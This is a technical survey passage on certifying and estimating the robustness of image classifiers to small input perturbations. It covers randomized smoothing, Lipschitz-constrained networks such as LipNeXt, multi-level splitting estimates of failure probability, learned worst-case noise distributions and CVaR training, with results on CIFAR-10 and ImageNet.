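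Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, argue that using a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number of samples causes little loss. The table of sample sizes partly supports this. When 90% of copies agree, cutting the number of copies from 100,000 to 1,000 lowers the radius from 0.63 to 0.56, but cutting it to 100 lowers the radius to 0.38. The loss is larger for nearly unanimous votes, which the largest radii depend on.

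Seferis and colleagues also applied smoothing to models that answer questions about images. They add noise to the image, use a second model to label each answer as harmful or harmless, and certify the majority label. They prove that the second model's mistakes only make the certificate more cautious, but the proof assumes this model errs equally often in both directions. If it mostly mistakes harmful answers for harmless ones, the majority vote can overstate how safe the answers are.

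Some faster or stronger methods invalidate the proof. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace the 100,000 runs of the network with a linear approximation of it around the clean image. They use this to calculate how noise would affect the outputs, then sample from a simple distribution fitted to the result. They report 81.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, in 0.7 seconds per image.

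This figure is not a certified accuracy in the sense used here. The confidence bound covers the error from sampling the fitted distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the real votes. A linear approximation around an image is also unlikely to hold 28 units away from it. In Lin and colleagues' own results for a network trained without noise, at σ = 0.5, the formula gave the right class a majority on 85.4% of images, but actual sampling found such a majority on only 8.4%.

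Nandy and colleagues raise certified accuracy by choosing σ separately for each image. The theorem assumes that σ stays the same when the attacker changes the input. If the system might choose another σ for the altered image, the certificate applies to a different classifier from the one that would classify that image, so the original guarantee does not cover the higher accuracy figures.

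## LipNeXt: certificates from networks with bounded sensitivity

Randomised smoothing needs thousands of runs of a network to certify one image. If the network is instead built so that its outputs can change only slowly as the input changes, a single run can certify the image, with no sampling error. LipNeXt, which appeared in January 2026, extended this approach to networks with up to 2 billion parameters.

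### From a margin to a radius

Let F(x) be the list of logits that a network computes for an input x. F is *Lipschitz* with constant L if

$$\|F(x') - F(x)\|_2 \;\le\; L\,\|x' - x\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

With L = 1, moving the input by some Euclidean distance moves the list of logits by at most the same distance.

Suppose an attacker changes x by δ, which lowers the top logit by a and raises a rival by b. Then a² + b² is at most L²‖δ‖². For a fixed a² + b², the sum a + b is largest when a and b are equal, so the gap between the two logits shrinks by at most √2 L‖δ‖. If M is the margin between the top two logits, the label therefore cannot change as long as

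$$\|\delta\|_2 \;<\; \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. The first has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a margin of 0.34, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24. The second, an ordinary ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 is enough to reach its decision boundary. Its Lipschitz constant must therefore be at least 100, so its large margin guarantees very little.

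According to *LiST* (2026), computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. But multiplying the constants of its layers gives an easy upper bound. A ReLU has a constant of 1, and a linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any vector.

The product can be far too high. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the product is 4, although together they leave every input unchanged. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they preserve all lengths. Multiplying them gives another orthogonal matrix, so the bound of 1 is exact for the linear layers.

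Once L is known, certifying an image takes one run of the network, a subtraction and a division. It requires no search for an adversarial example because L bounds the effect of changes in every direction. The calculation also gives a certified radius for each image, while a verifier usually checks only whether the image is robust at one chosen ε.

Smoothing fits the same scheme. Brau and colleagues show that if p(x) is a smoothed classifier's vote share, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ for any base network. The certified radius of Cohen and colleagues follows directly from this.

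### What the constraint costs

Setting L to 1 still allows any decision boundary, since dividing all the logits by L leaves every label unchanged. With two classes, the ideal score is the distance to the boundary, which has a constant of 1 and gives the largest possible certificate. It is hard to approximate this function with layers that each have a constant of at most 1.

ReLUs make this harder, as a network for the absolute value |x| shows. Let the first layer turn x into the pair (x, −x)/√2, which preserves length. A ReLU then sets one of the two numbers to zero, and the largest multiple of |x| that a last layer with a constant of 1 can produce is |x|/2. This halves the slope and therefore the certified radius. Lipschitz networks therefore often use MinMax, which sorts pairs of numbers instead of discarding the negative ones. It turns the same pair into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, from which the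 last layer can recover |x|.

Attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies parts of the input together, which makes it more sensitive as the input grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

In practice, Lipschitz networks tend to underfit. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) report in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that LiResNet, a leading earlier design, stopped improving much after about a dozen blocks and at that size could not even overfit the CIFAR-10 training set. They suspect that the slight looseness in each layer's bound multiplies across a deep network and constrains training too much. Adding eight large fully connected layers, which often cause overfitting in ordinary networks, raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 from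 70.0% to 73.4%.

### How LipNeXt keeps lengths fixed

Earlier methods usually let training adjust unconstrained numbers and converted them into orthogonal or nearly orthogonal weights at every step, which is slow for large matrices. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson instead update the orthogonal matrices directly:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient for a weight matrix X.
2. Remove the part of it that would make X stop being orthogonal.
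3. Convert the rest into a small matrix A with Aᵀ = −A.
4. Replace X with X exp(A), which is again orthogonal.

In two dimensions, this update is a rotation by a small angle. If the angle is 0.01 radians, using I + A instead of exp(A) would stretch all lengths by 0.005%. After 100,000 such steps, lengths would be about 150 times larger. LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2 for small steps, which reduces the total growth to about 0.01%, and more terms for larger steps. After each pass through the training data, it replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

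The network also has to combine information from neighbouring parts of the image, which convolutions normally do. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead. In each block, a quarter of the channels move by one position, split equally among the four directions, and the rest stay where they are. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6% without the shifts, and to 67.4% when every channel was shifted.

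Training must also produce large margins, because even with a Lipschitz constant L of 1, the certified radius is tiny if the top two logits are almost equal. LipNeXt's loss builds on an earlier idea of adding an extra class, whose logit is the highest logit among the wrong classes plus √2 Lε. The correct class has a higher logit than this extra class exactly when the image is certified at radius ε.

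The largest LipNeXt networks are practical to train partly because they use bfloat16, a fast number format with low precision. But the certificate, like a verifier's proof, assumes exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates on three small networks. In the usual 32-bit format, they occurred only at radii of about 0.000002 or less, unless an attacker had chosen the weights. In float16, a 16-bit format, they occurred at radii of up to 0.009.

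Rounding errors in bfloat16 are about eight times larger than in float16, so by the same scaling, false certificates might occur at radii of up to about 0.07. That is half of 36/255, the smallest radius reported for LipNeXt. This extrapolation is rough, and it matters only if the network also runs in bfloat16 when it certifies images. Using a more precise format for certification would remove much of the doubt.

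### Accuracy by radius

These are clean and certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 for ℓ2 balls:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | no | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
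| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At about the same size as BRONet, LipNeXt is 0.6 points better at the smallest radius and 3.4 points better at the largest. Among the networks trained without generated images, AOL has the best result at radius 108/255 but much lower clean accuracy.

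On ImageNet, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained separate networks for two radii:

| Network | Parameters | Clean, for radius 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, for radius 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
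| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The eight-point improvement at radius 1 is large, although the only earlier network in that comparison is about 40 times smaller. At 36/255, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of BRONet trained with generated images. Part of LipNeXt's advantage is that it is fast for its size. A pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the 1-billion-parameter version and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which has less than a tenth as many parameters.

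Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained more networks on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to study the effect of size. Making a 32-layer network four times as wide, which multiplies its parameters by about 16, raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, and each increase in width helped. Depth helped less, as going from 32 to 64 layers added 0.7 points and going to 128 added nothing.

### Compared with smoothing and adversarial training

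Smoothing still certifies a much larger share of images at the same radius. On ImageNet at radius 1, Salman and colleagues certified 45% of 500 test images in 2019, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. Their clean accuracy was also higher, at 55% compared with LipNeXt's 41%. Even the original smoothing method of Cohen and colleagues certified 37%.

The gap on CIFAR-10 is smaller but clear. Hu and colleagues certified 69.5% at radius 0.25, 52.2% at 0.5 and 35.1% at 1.0 with their improved LiResNet. These figures are higher than those of Cohen and colleagues at all three radii. The smoothed classifiers of Carlini and colleagues, which used extra data, certified about 10 points more than LiResNet at 0.25 and 13 more at 0.5, but almost the same at 1.0. LipNeXt's best result at radius 108/255 (0.424) is 55.8%, while Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% at the slightly larger radius of 0.435. Part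 of that gap may arise because Salman and colleagues reported the best of many networks.

An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.435 is just large enough to contain the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. IBP-based training certifies about 65% of images for that ℓ∞ ball, so LipNeXt is not the best choice for an ℓ∞ guarantee either.

LipNeXt compares better with the adversarially trained networks of De Bartolomeis and colleagues, which had 70.2% accuracy under attack at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 61.4% at 72/255. The largest LipNeXt network has certified accuracies of 81.7% and 68.6% at these radii, so it is certainly more robust on the test set, barring rounding problems. Without generated images, LipNeXt is still more robust at 36/255, but at 72/255 its certified accuracy is below their accuracy under attack, so either could be more robust. A stronger adversarially trained baseline might change these results.

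### Where generated images stop helping

The CIFAR-10 table shows how much certified training can gain from generated images. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, measured this gain for four Lipschitz architectures, two designed for ℓ∞ balls and two for ℓ2 balls. A diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set supplied 70% of the images in each training pass. Each pass stayed the same length, so the generated images did not add to the training time.

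| Network | Ball | Certified, real images only | Certified, best with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 34.00% | 37.53% |
| SortNet, no dropout | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 36.50% | 41.78% |
| LOT, largest version | ℓ2, 36/255 | 64.39% | 69.05% |
| LiResNet, largest version | ℓ2, 36/255 | 65.21% | 68.12% |

SortNet's gain of 5.28 points is the largest, but it somewhat overstates the benefit of generated images. With dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting, SortNet reached 39.72% on real images alone, so generated images improved its best result by only about two points. Another certified method, based on bound propagation, did much worse with generated images.

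The gains levelled off at about 1 million generated images. In the preprint of the same study, *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), the largest LOT network certified 68.93% with 1 million, 69.05% with 5 million and 69.03% with 10 million. Training processed about 21 million generated images, counting repeats, so it was long enough to make use of the larger sets.

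Adversarial training keeps improving with more generated images for longer than certified training does. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) reports gains of about 2.5 points on each of two networks when the number of generated images rose from 1 million to 100 million. The certified experiments stopped at 10 million images, but they showed almost no gain between 1 million and 10 million.

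Altstidl and colleagues attribute the difference to the gap between training and test accuracy. Generated images helped most where they narrowed this gap most, and a Lipschitz network seems to need fewer of them to close it. Once the gap is closed, the network is limited by how well it can fit the data. Hu and colleagues suggest that generated images also help because they are easier to classify on average, so the network uses less of its limited capacity on unusual images.

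Brau and colleagues are more optimistic about data. They write that certified accuracy rises steadily with the number of generated images, and cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%. That rate can't continue into the millions, since LOT gained only 0.1 points when its images increased from 1 million to 10 million, which is more than three doublings.

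LipNeXt mostly supports the conclusion of Altstidl and colleagues that, once there is enough data, further gains have to come from larger networks and better algorithms. With generated images, doubling LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy by 2.5 points at radius 36/255, but by less than one point at the two larger radii. Without generated images, growing from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered certified accuracy at both larger radii. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson attribute this to overfitting, so large Lipschitz networks can still have too little data.

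Extra images might keep helping networks of this size beyond the point where they stopped helping the much smaller networks in the 2024 study. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson did not test this. They used an existing set of generated images for CIFAR-10 and none for ImageNet. Generated images added 3.1 points to BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet, so they may also improve the billion-parameter networks.

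## Estimating the share of a ball that fails

A certificate does not show what share of an image's ball a network misclassifies. Webb and colleagues estimate this share, the failure probability, using only runs of the network, so their method works with any architecture. The share is hard to estimate because failures may be so rare that ordinary random testing never finds one.

### How much random testing can rule out

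If the failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

About 300 draws without a failure are therefore enough to conclude that p is below 1%, but a million without a failure show only that p is below about 3 in a million.

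Measuring p takes more draws than bounding it. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) gives the relative error of plain sampling with n draws as √((1 − p)/(np)), so an error of 10% requires about 100/p draws. A failure probability of one in a billion would require about 100 billion draws. Webb and colleagues needed around an hour for 5 million draws on a CIFAR-100 network with about 2 million parameters. At that speed, 100 billion draws would take more than two years.

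### Multi-level splitting

Multi-level splitting breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) traces the technique to the 1950s, when Kahn and Harris used it to study particle transmission. Webb and colleagues adapted a version that chooses the intermediate events as it runs.

Each point x in the ball gets a score s(x), which is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the right class. The network fails at x if the score is zero or more. For a rising series of levels L₁, L₂, …, L_K, with L_K = 0 and L₀ = −∞,

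$$p_{\text{fail}} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\big[s(x)\ge L_k \,\big|\, s(x)\ge L_{k-1}\big].$$

If the levels are close together, every factor is large enough to estimate by ordinary counting. With typical settings, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random points from the ball and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top 10% of the points reach. If at least 10% of them already fail, set it at zero instead.
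3. Record the share of points at or above the level and discard the rest.
4. Copy survivors at random until there are 10,000 points again.
5. Move each copy many times. Each move proposes a small random step and accepts it only if the new point is still in the ball and at or above the level. Otherwise the copy stays where it is.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the level is zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

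Step 5 is a Markov chain, a random process in which each position depends only on the one before. Its moves spread the copies over the region above the current level, and about a tenth of them should reach the next level. Without these moves, the copies would stay identical to the points they came from, and no point could score higher than the best of the original 10,000.

The linear classifier with 3,072 weights gives an example with a known answer. With a margin of 5, it fails when random changes lower its total by at least 5, which happens on about 3 in 10 million draws. An ideal run would set these levels:

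| Level | Total at this level | Share of points that reach it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.71 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.66 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 10% | 0.001 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 10% | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 10% | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 10% | 0.000001 |
| 7 | 0 | 32% | 0.00000032 |

With 1,000 moves per copy, the six rounds of moves take about 60 million runs of the classifier. If the moves worked perfectly, the relative error would be about 7.5%, and plain sampling would need about nine times as many runs to match it. Splitting's advantage grows quickly as failures get rarer. At a failure probability of one in a trillion, splitting needs about 110 million runs for an error of around 10%, while plain sampling needs 100 trillion for the same error.

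If the ball contains no errors, the level never reaches zero and the algorithm would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore set a threshold, P_min. The product can only fall as the run continues, so once it drops below P_min, the algorithm stops and returns zero. A positive estimate always comes with misclassified points, which prove that the network is not robust. An estimate of zero is evidence that failures are very rare, but not proof that there are none.

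### Checks against exact answers

The first experiment used a network small enough to verify exactly. It has six inputs and predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verifiers had established that 172 of the benchmark's 500 properties can be violated and the other 328 cannot. Webb and colleagues ran splitting on all 500 and compared the results with 10 billion plain draws per property.

Splitting found a counterexample for all 172 violable properties, while plain sampling missed 8 of the rarest. Both methods correctly gave zero for the other 328. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling. For the 8 properties it missed, plain sampling still supports an upper bound of 3 in 10 billion on the share that fails, but it doesn't show that the share is zero.

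Webb and colleagues then tested an image classifier with two hidden layers on ten test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Splitting gave estimates close to those from 5 billion plain draws wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work. On MNIST, 250 moves per copy gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 has about four times as many input values and needed more moves. Splitting also agreed with plain sampling on the larger CIFAR-100 network, where each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

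Letting 25% or 50% of the points survive each round biased the estimates for rarer failures, especially with few moves per copy, although keeping more points reduces the variance of the estimate in theory. A higher survival rate means more rounds, so errors from imperfect moves can build up more.

### An estimate and a certificate for the same images

In another experiment, Webb and colleagues followed a convolutional MNIST network through 100 passes of ordinary training and 100 passes of Wong and Kolter's certified training, which raised ε gradually to 0.1. They estimated the failure probability at several stages for 50 test images at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with P_min set to exp(−250), roughly 1 in 10¹⁰⁹.

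At ε = 0.1, the network was mostly robust by this measure before certified training began. Certified training improved robustness at 0.2, but at 0.3 robustness started to fall after about 20 passes. The graphics processor ran out of memory when computing certificates at 0.2 and 0.3, and also at 0.1 before the 32nd pass.

For the later stages at ε = 0.1, both methods gave a score for the same 50 images:

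$$\text{share certified} \;\le\; \text{share truly robust} \;\le\; \text{share with an estimate of zero}.$$

The upper bound holds even if the sampling works badly, because a robust image has no misclassified points to find and its estimate is always zero. Splitting acts here as a gradient-free attack, and the share of images on which it finds no error is a kind of attacked accuracy.

Suppose 40 of the 50 images had certificates and 48 had estimates of zero. The true robust share of the 50 would be between 80% and 96%, and the eight images in between could be of three kinds:

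- The image is robust, but Wong and Kolter's bound is too loose to prove it.
- The image has errors, but their probability is below P_min.
- The image has errors with a probability above P_min, but splitting missed them.

We cannot tell these cases apart using the two scores. The 16-point gap is therefore not a failure probability or an estimate of how many images have rare errors. A narrower gap later in training does not necessarily mean the network is more robust, since certified training also tightens the bound.

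A gradient attack could remove some images from the gap by finding their errors, and a complete verifier could settle others. Webb and colleagues point out that lowering P_min tightens the upper bound, but this helps only with the images that the verifier would settle. The sample is also small. Even if all 50 images had estimates of zero, up to about 6% of all test images could still have errors that splitting can find, by the 3/n rule.

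### Errors that splitting misses

Webb and colleagues say that their method may be unsuitable when there is a real adversary, because the errors may have a probability below P_min. For example, the linear classifier with a margin of 48.2 has a failure probability of at most exp(−384), so the method would give an estimate of zero with P_min set to exp(−250), although a single gradient step finds an error. A sharper bound puts the failure probability under uniform noise below exp(−1250), so P_min would have to be lower than that to detect such errors.

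They add that errors may have zero probability under the chosen distribution, which can happen when the distribution covers only part of the ball. If every perturbation brightens or darkens the whole image by one random amount, the possible inputs form a line inside a box of 3,072 dimensions. The network could misclassify almost everything off that line and still have a failure probability of zero.

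Markov chains can also miss errors that are far more common than P_min. Bréhier and colleagues proved that splitting is correct on average if the points at each level are independent draws from the region above it. They note that moves like those in step 5 introduce bias and correlation, which vanish only as the number of moves goes to infinity.

For example, suppose the score has two peaks inside the ball. One is broad and stays just below zero, so it contains no errors. The other takes up a billionth of the ball, is surrounded by low scores, and contains all the errors. The chance that any of the 10,000 starting points lands on the narrow peak is 1 in 100,000. The surviving points will therefore almost always end up on the broad peak, and small steps cannot take them through the low scores to the narrow one. The estimate will then be zero, although the failure probability may be close to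 one in a billion.

Repeating the run would not reveal this problem, because nearly every run would miss the same peak. The very small error bars that Webb and colleagues report, based on 30 runs, therefore show only that the estimates are consistent across runs. Agreement with plain sampling is better evidence, but it is possible only for failures common enough for plain sampling to find. The collision benchmark is useful because it compared estimates for rarer failures with exact answers, though with only six inputs.

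Splitting can also overestimate. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a standard version on 100 MNIST images. It gave an average failure probability of 0.96%, compared with about 0.40% from a million plain draws per image. They attribute the error to badly placed thresholds on the score, and reduced the average error by a factor of 400 to 500 by learning the score from labelled examples of failures and non-failures. The problem is the choice of score more than splitting itself. Webb and colleagues' rule uses misclassification itself as the last level, so a badly chosen score cannot turn a correct answer into a failure.

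Wang and colleagues also prove that, with 95% confidence, their estimate is at most 20 times the true probability, provided that the moves do not bias the estimate upwards. This guarantee limits only overestimates, whereas someone deciding whether a system is safe would need a guarantee that the true probability is not far above the estimate.

### Faster estimators

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) surveys fifteen papers on measuring this kind of robustness. Some improve splitting. One variant discards only the lowest-scoring point in each round, which Bréhier and colleagues proved is the most efficient choice when there are many points and the sampling is exact. Another replaces random steps with gradient-guided ones, as Webb and colleagues had suggested. Other methods compute bounds on the network's outputs and use a concentration inequality, such as Hoeffding's,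 to bound the failure probability without sampling failures.

Importance sampling draws points from a distribution that makes failures common, then weights each failure to correct for the change. For Gaussian inputs, a natural choice is to centre this distribution on the most likely failing point. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, show why one such point may not be enough. Suppose a single input x follows a standard normal distribution and the system fails when x is above 5 or below −5. Sampling around 5 easily finds failures above 5, but it finds one below −5 only about once in 10²³ draws, and a failure at −5 would have a weight of about 2 × 10¹⁶. In practice, every run would give about half the true probability.

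Bai and colleagues solve this by searching for all such points with mixed integer programming, the technique behind some complete verifiers. Each search excludes the regions that earlier points already cover. Their method is guaranteed to be efficient when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (or a mixture of Gaussians) and the model is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. The search has the same difficulties with large networks as exact verification.

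Han and colleagues avoid most of the sampling by treating the network as linear near the image. With two classes and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the probability of keeping the label is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g(x)}{\sigma\,\|\nabla g(x)\|}\right),$$

where g is the lead of the right class over the other and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With more classes, adding up the chances of crossing each boundary would count some points twice, so they use a normal distribution with one dimension for each wrong class. A second version averages g and its gradient over a few noisy copies of the image, which gives a better linear fit when the noise is large.

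On 50 CIFAR-10 images, plain sampling with 10,000 draws per image took almost 20 minutes on a graphics processor. The first formula took 2 seconds and the second, with five noisy copies, took 6. Both formulas were more accurate for small amounts of noise and for networks trained to be smoother. But Han and colleagues checked them against only 10,000 draws per image, too few to test failure probabilities much below 3 in 10,000. For rarer failures, the formulas depend on the network staying nearly linear out to the inputs it misclassifies.

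### When nobody knows the distribution

All these methods take the distribution of perturbations as given, but the failure probability can depend heavily on it. For the linear classifier, three distributions in the same ball gave failure probabilities from 3 in 10 million to 47%. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right distribution is rarely known in practice, and proposes reporting the lowest accuracy over a set of plausible distributions.

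They search for the worst distribution by training a second, small network. It produces a mixture of bell curves, from which they draw a low-resolution pattern, enlarge it to the size of the image and squeeze it into the ball. They train the small network to reduce the classifier's lead for the right class, then measure accuracy on fresh draws. The mixture may be the same for all images, or depend on the label, the image or both. These are the results for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, as a share of the images it classified correctly before any perturbation:

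| Perturbations | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.71% | 99.30% | 97.26% |
| Learned, same for all images | 97.51% | 91.10% | 73.25% |
| Learned, depends on label | 95.57% | 86.51% | 64.88% |
| Learned, depends on image | 98.67% | 95.01% | 84.17% |
| Learned, depends on both | 96.77% | 90.98% | 76.27% |
| Ten-step PGD | 34.91% | 6.33% | 0.05% |

At 16/255, random perturbations from the worst distribution found caused errors about 13 times as often as uniform noise. This is probably partly because enlarging a small pattern changes neighbouring pixels together, so the effects of those changes cancel less.

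The table shows that Wang and colleagues' search can miss the worst distribution by a wide margin, although they describe their estimates as conservative. They prove that the lowest accuracy with image-dependent distributions cannot be higher than with a distribution shared by all images, since a distribution that may depend on the image can also ignore it. Yet at 16/255 the search lowered accuracy only to 84.17% with image-dependent distributions, compared with 73.25% with a shared one. The estimates are therefore upper bounds on the true minimum, much as attacked accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

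Someone still has to decide which distributions of perturbations are plausible, and a larger set moves the answer closer to the worst case. Wang and colleagues also prove that if the set includes distributions that always produce one particular perturbation for each image, the lowest accuracy over the set equals true robust accuracy.

### From one image to a whole dataset

Mu and Lim propose a single number for the whole network instead of probabilistic accuracy with its tolerance ρ. Their measure, *tower robustness*, is the probability that the network is correct at a random point in the ball around a random input. It is the same average over inputs and perturbations on which the hypothetical networks A and B both scored 90%.

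To bound it, they test each image separately. An exact binomial test checks whether the failure probability is at most ρ, with a chance of at most α of reaching the wrong conclusion. If a share P of the images pass, tower robustness is at least

$$(1-\rho)\,\frac{P-\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

The factor 1 − ρ appears because an image that passes may still fail on a share ρ of its ball, while an image that does not pass is counted as failing on its whole ball. If every image passes with ρ and α both at 10%, the bound is 73.6%. At 1% each, it is 97.0%. Stricter tests can therefore raise the guarantee, whereas probabilistic accuracy rises when the tolerance is looser.

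On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network trained to reduce its loss on the worst share of random perturbations had the highest lower bound, above 90.6%. PGD adversarial training came second, slightly above 80%. A network trained for certification with small boxes had one of the lowest bounds, even though Mu and Lim used deterministic certificates where they could and sampled only for the remaining images.

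The bound treats P as known, but a test set only gives an estimate of it. Drawing one random point from the ball around each of 10,000 test images would be simpler and give a tighter guarantee for the same quantity. This takes 10,000 runs of the network, and by Hoeffding's inequality, the true average is at most about 1.2 percentage points below the measured accuracy, with 95% confidence. The separate tests are more useful for finding which images fail often, which the average doesn't show.

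## Training against most perturbations instead of all

Networks can also be trained for a low failure probability. Robey and colleagues let a network fail on a small share ρ of the ball around each training image and minimise the loss on the rest. On CIFAR-10, their network was more accurate than an adversarially trained one on clean images and under random perturbations, but its accuracy fell below 1% under a PGD attack.

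### Between the average and the maximum

Training on random noise minimises the average loss over the ball, while adversarial training tries to minimise the maximum. Suppose the loss around one image is 0.1 on 99% of the ball and 5 on the other 1%. The average is about 0.15, so the bad region raises it by only about 0.05. The maximum is 5, and it would still be 5 if the bad region filled only a trillionth of the ball.

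Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a sliding scale between these two extremes, based on the q-norm of the loss:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell^{\,q}]\big)^{1/q}.$$

The q-norm of the loss equals the average loss at q = 1 and approaches the maximum as q grows. The soft maximum, (1/t) log E[exp(tℓ)], also moves from the average to the maximum as t grows. Robey and colleagues object that neither q nor t indicates how much of the ball is safe. The q-norm is also hard to compute during training, and the gradient of the soft maximum becomes unstable when t is large.

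They use a quantile instead, the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of the ball. These are the values of each objective for the example:

| Objective | Setting | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average | – | 0.15 |
| q-norm | q = 10 | 3.2 |
| Soft maximum | t = 1 | 0.95 |
| Soft maximum | t = 10 | 4.5 |
| Quantile | ρ = 5% | 0.10 |
| Average over the worst share | ρ = 5% | 1.08 |
| Maximum | – | 5 |

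### Training on the worst share

The quantile is hard to minimise directly because it is neither smooth nor convex. In the example, it also stays at 0.1 whatever the loss in the bad region, so minimising it need not reduce the loss there. Robey and colleagues therefore replace it with its tightest convex upper bound, the average loss over the worst share ρ of the ball. In finance, this average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

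A low CVaR limits the failure probability. With cross-entropy, the loss at any misclassified point is at least log 2, or about 0.69, because the correct class has at most half the probability there. If the CVaR is below 0.69, the network therefore fails on less than a share ρ of the ball. A low failure probability does not guarantee a low CVaR, since the network in the example fails on at most 1% of the ball but has a CVaR of 1.08.

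CVaR is practical to minimise because it equals

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\Big\{\alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\max(\ell-\alpha,\,0)\big]\Big\},$$

where the best threshold α is the quantile itself. For each image, training works as follows:

1. Draw 20 random perturbations from the ball and compute the loss at each.
2. Raise α if more than a share ρ of these losses reach it, and lower α if fewer do.
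3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 several times with fresh draws.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the amount by which the losses exceed α.

Twenty draws are too few for a tolerance of 1%, because 1% of 20 draws is a fifth of one draw. The formula then gives the largest of the 20 losses, but on average about 5% of the ball has a higher loss.

Robey and colleagues tried values of ρ from 0.01 to 4 and found that larger ones tended to give better probabilistic accuracy, possibly because training was unstable at small ones. A value above 1 no longer describes a share of the ball, and step 2 can then only lower α. If α starts at zero, step 4 therefore reduces the plain average loss over the random draws. Robey and colleagues kept whichever value scored best, so some of their networks may have trained on something close to the average loss under noise.

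### Results on CIFAR-10

These are their results for a ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255. The last two columns give probabilistic accuracy, the share of test images whose failure probability is at most ρ.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | ρ = 10% | ρ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 86.35% | 79.17% |
| Random noise | 94.21% | 1.08% | 86.35% | 79.19% |
| q-norm | 85.07% | 3.24% | 79.50% | 74.76% |
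| PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 83.18% | 82.32% |
| Robey and colleagues | 93.82% | 0.71% | 91.45% | 88.55% |

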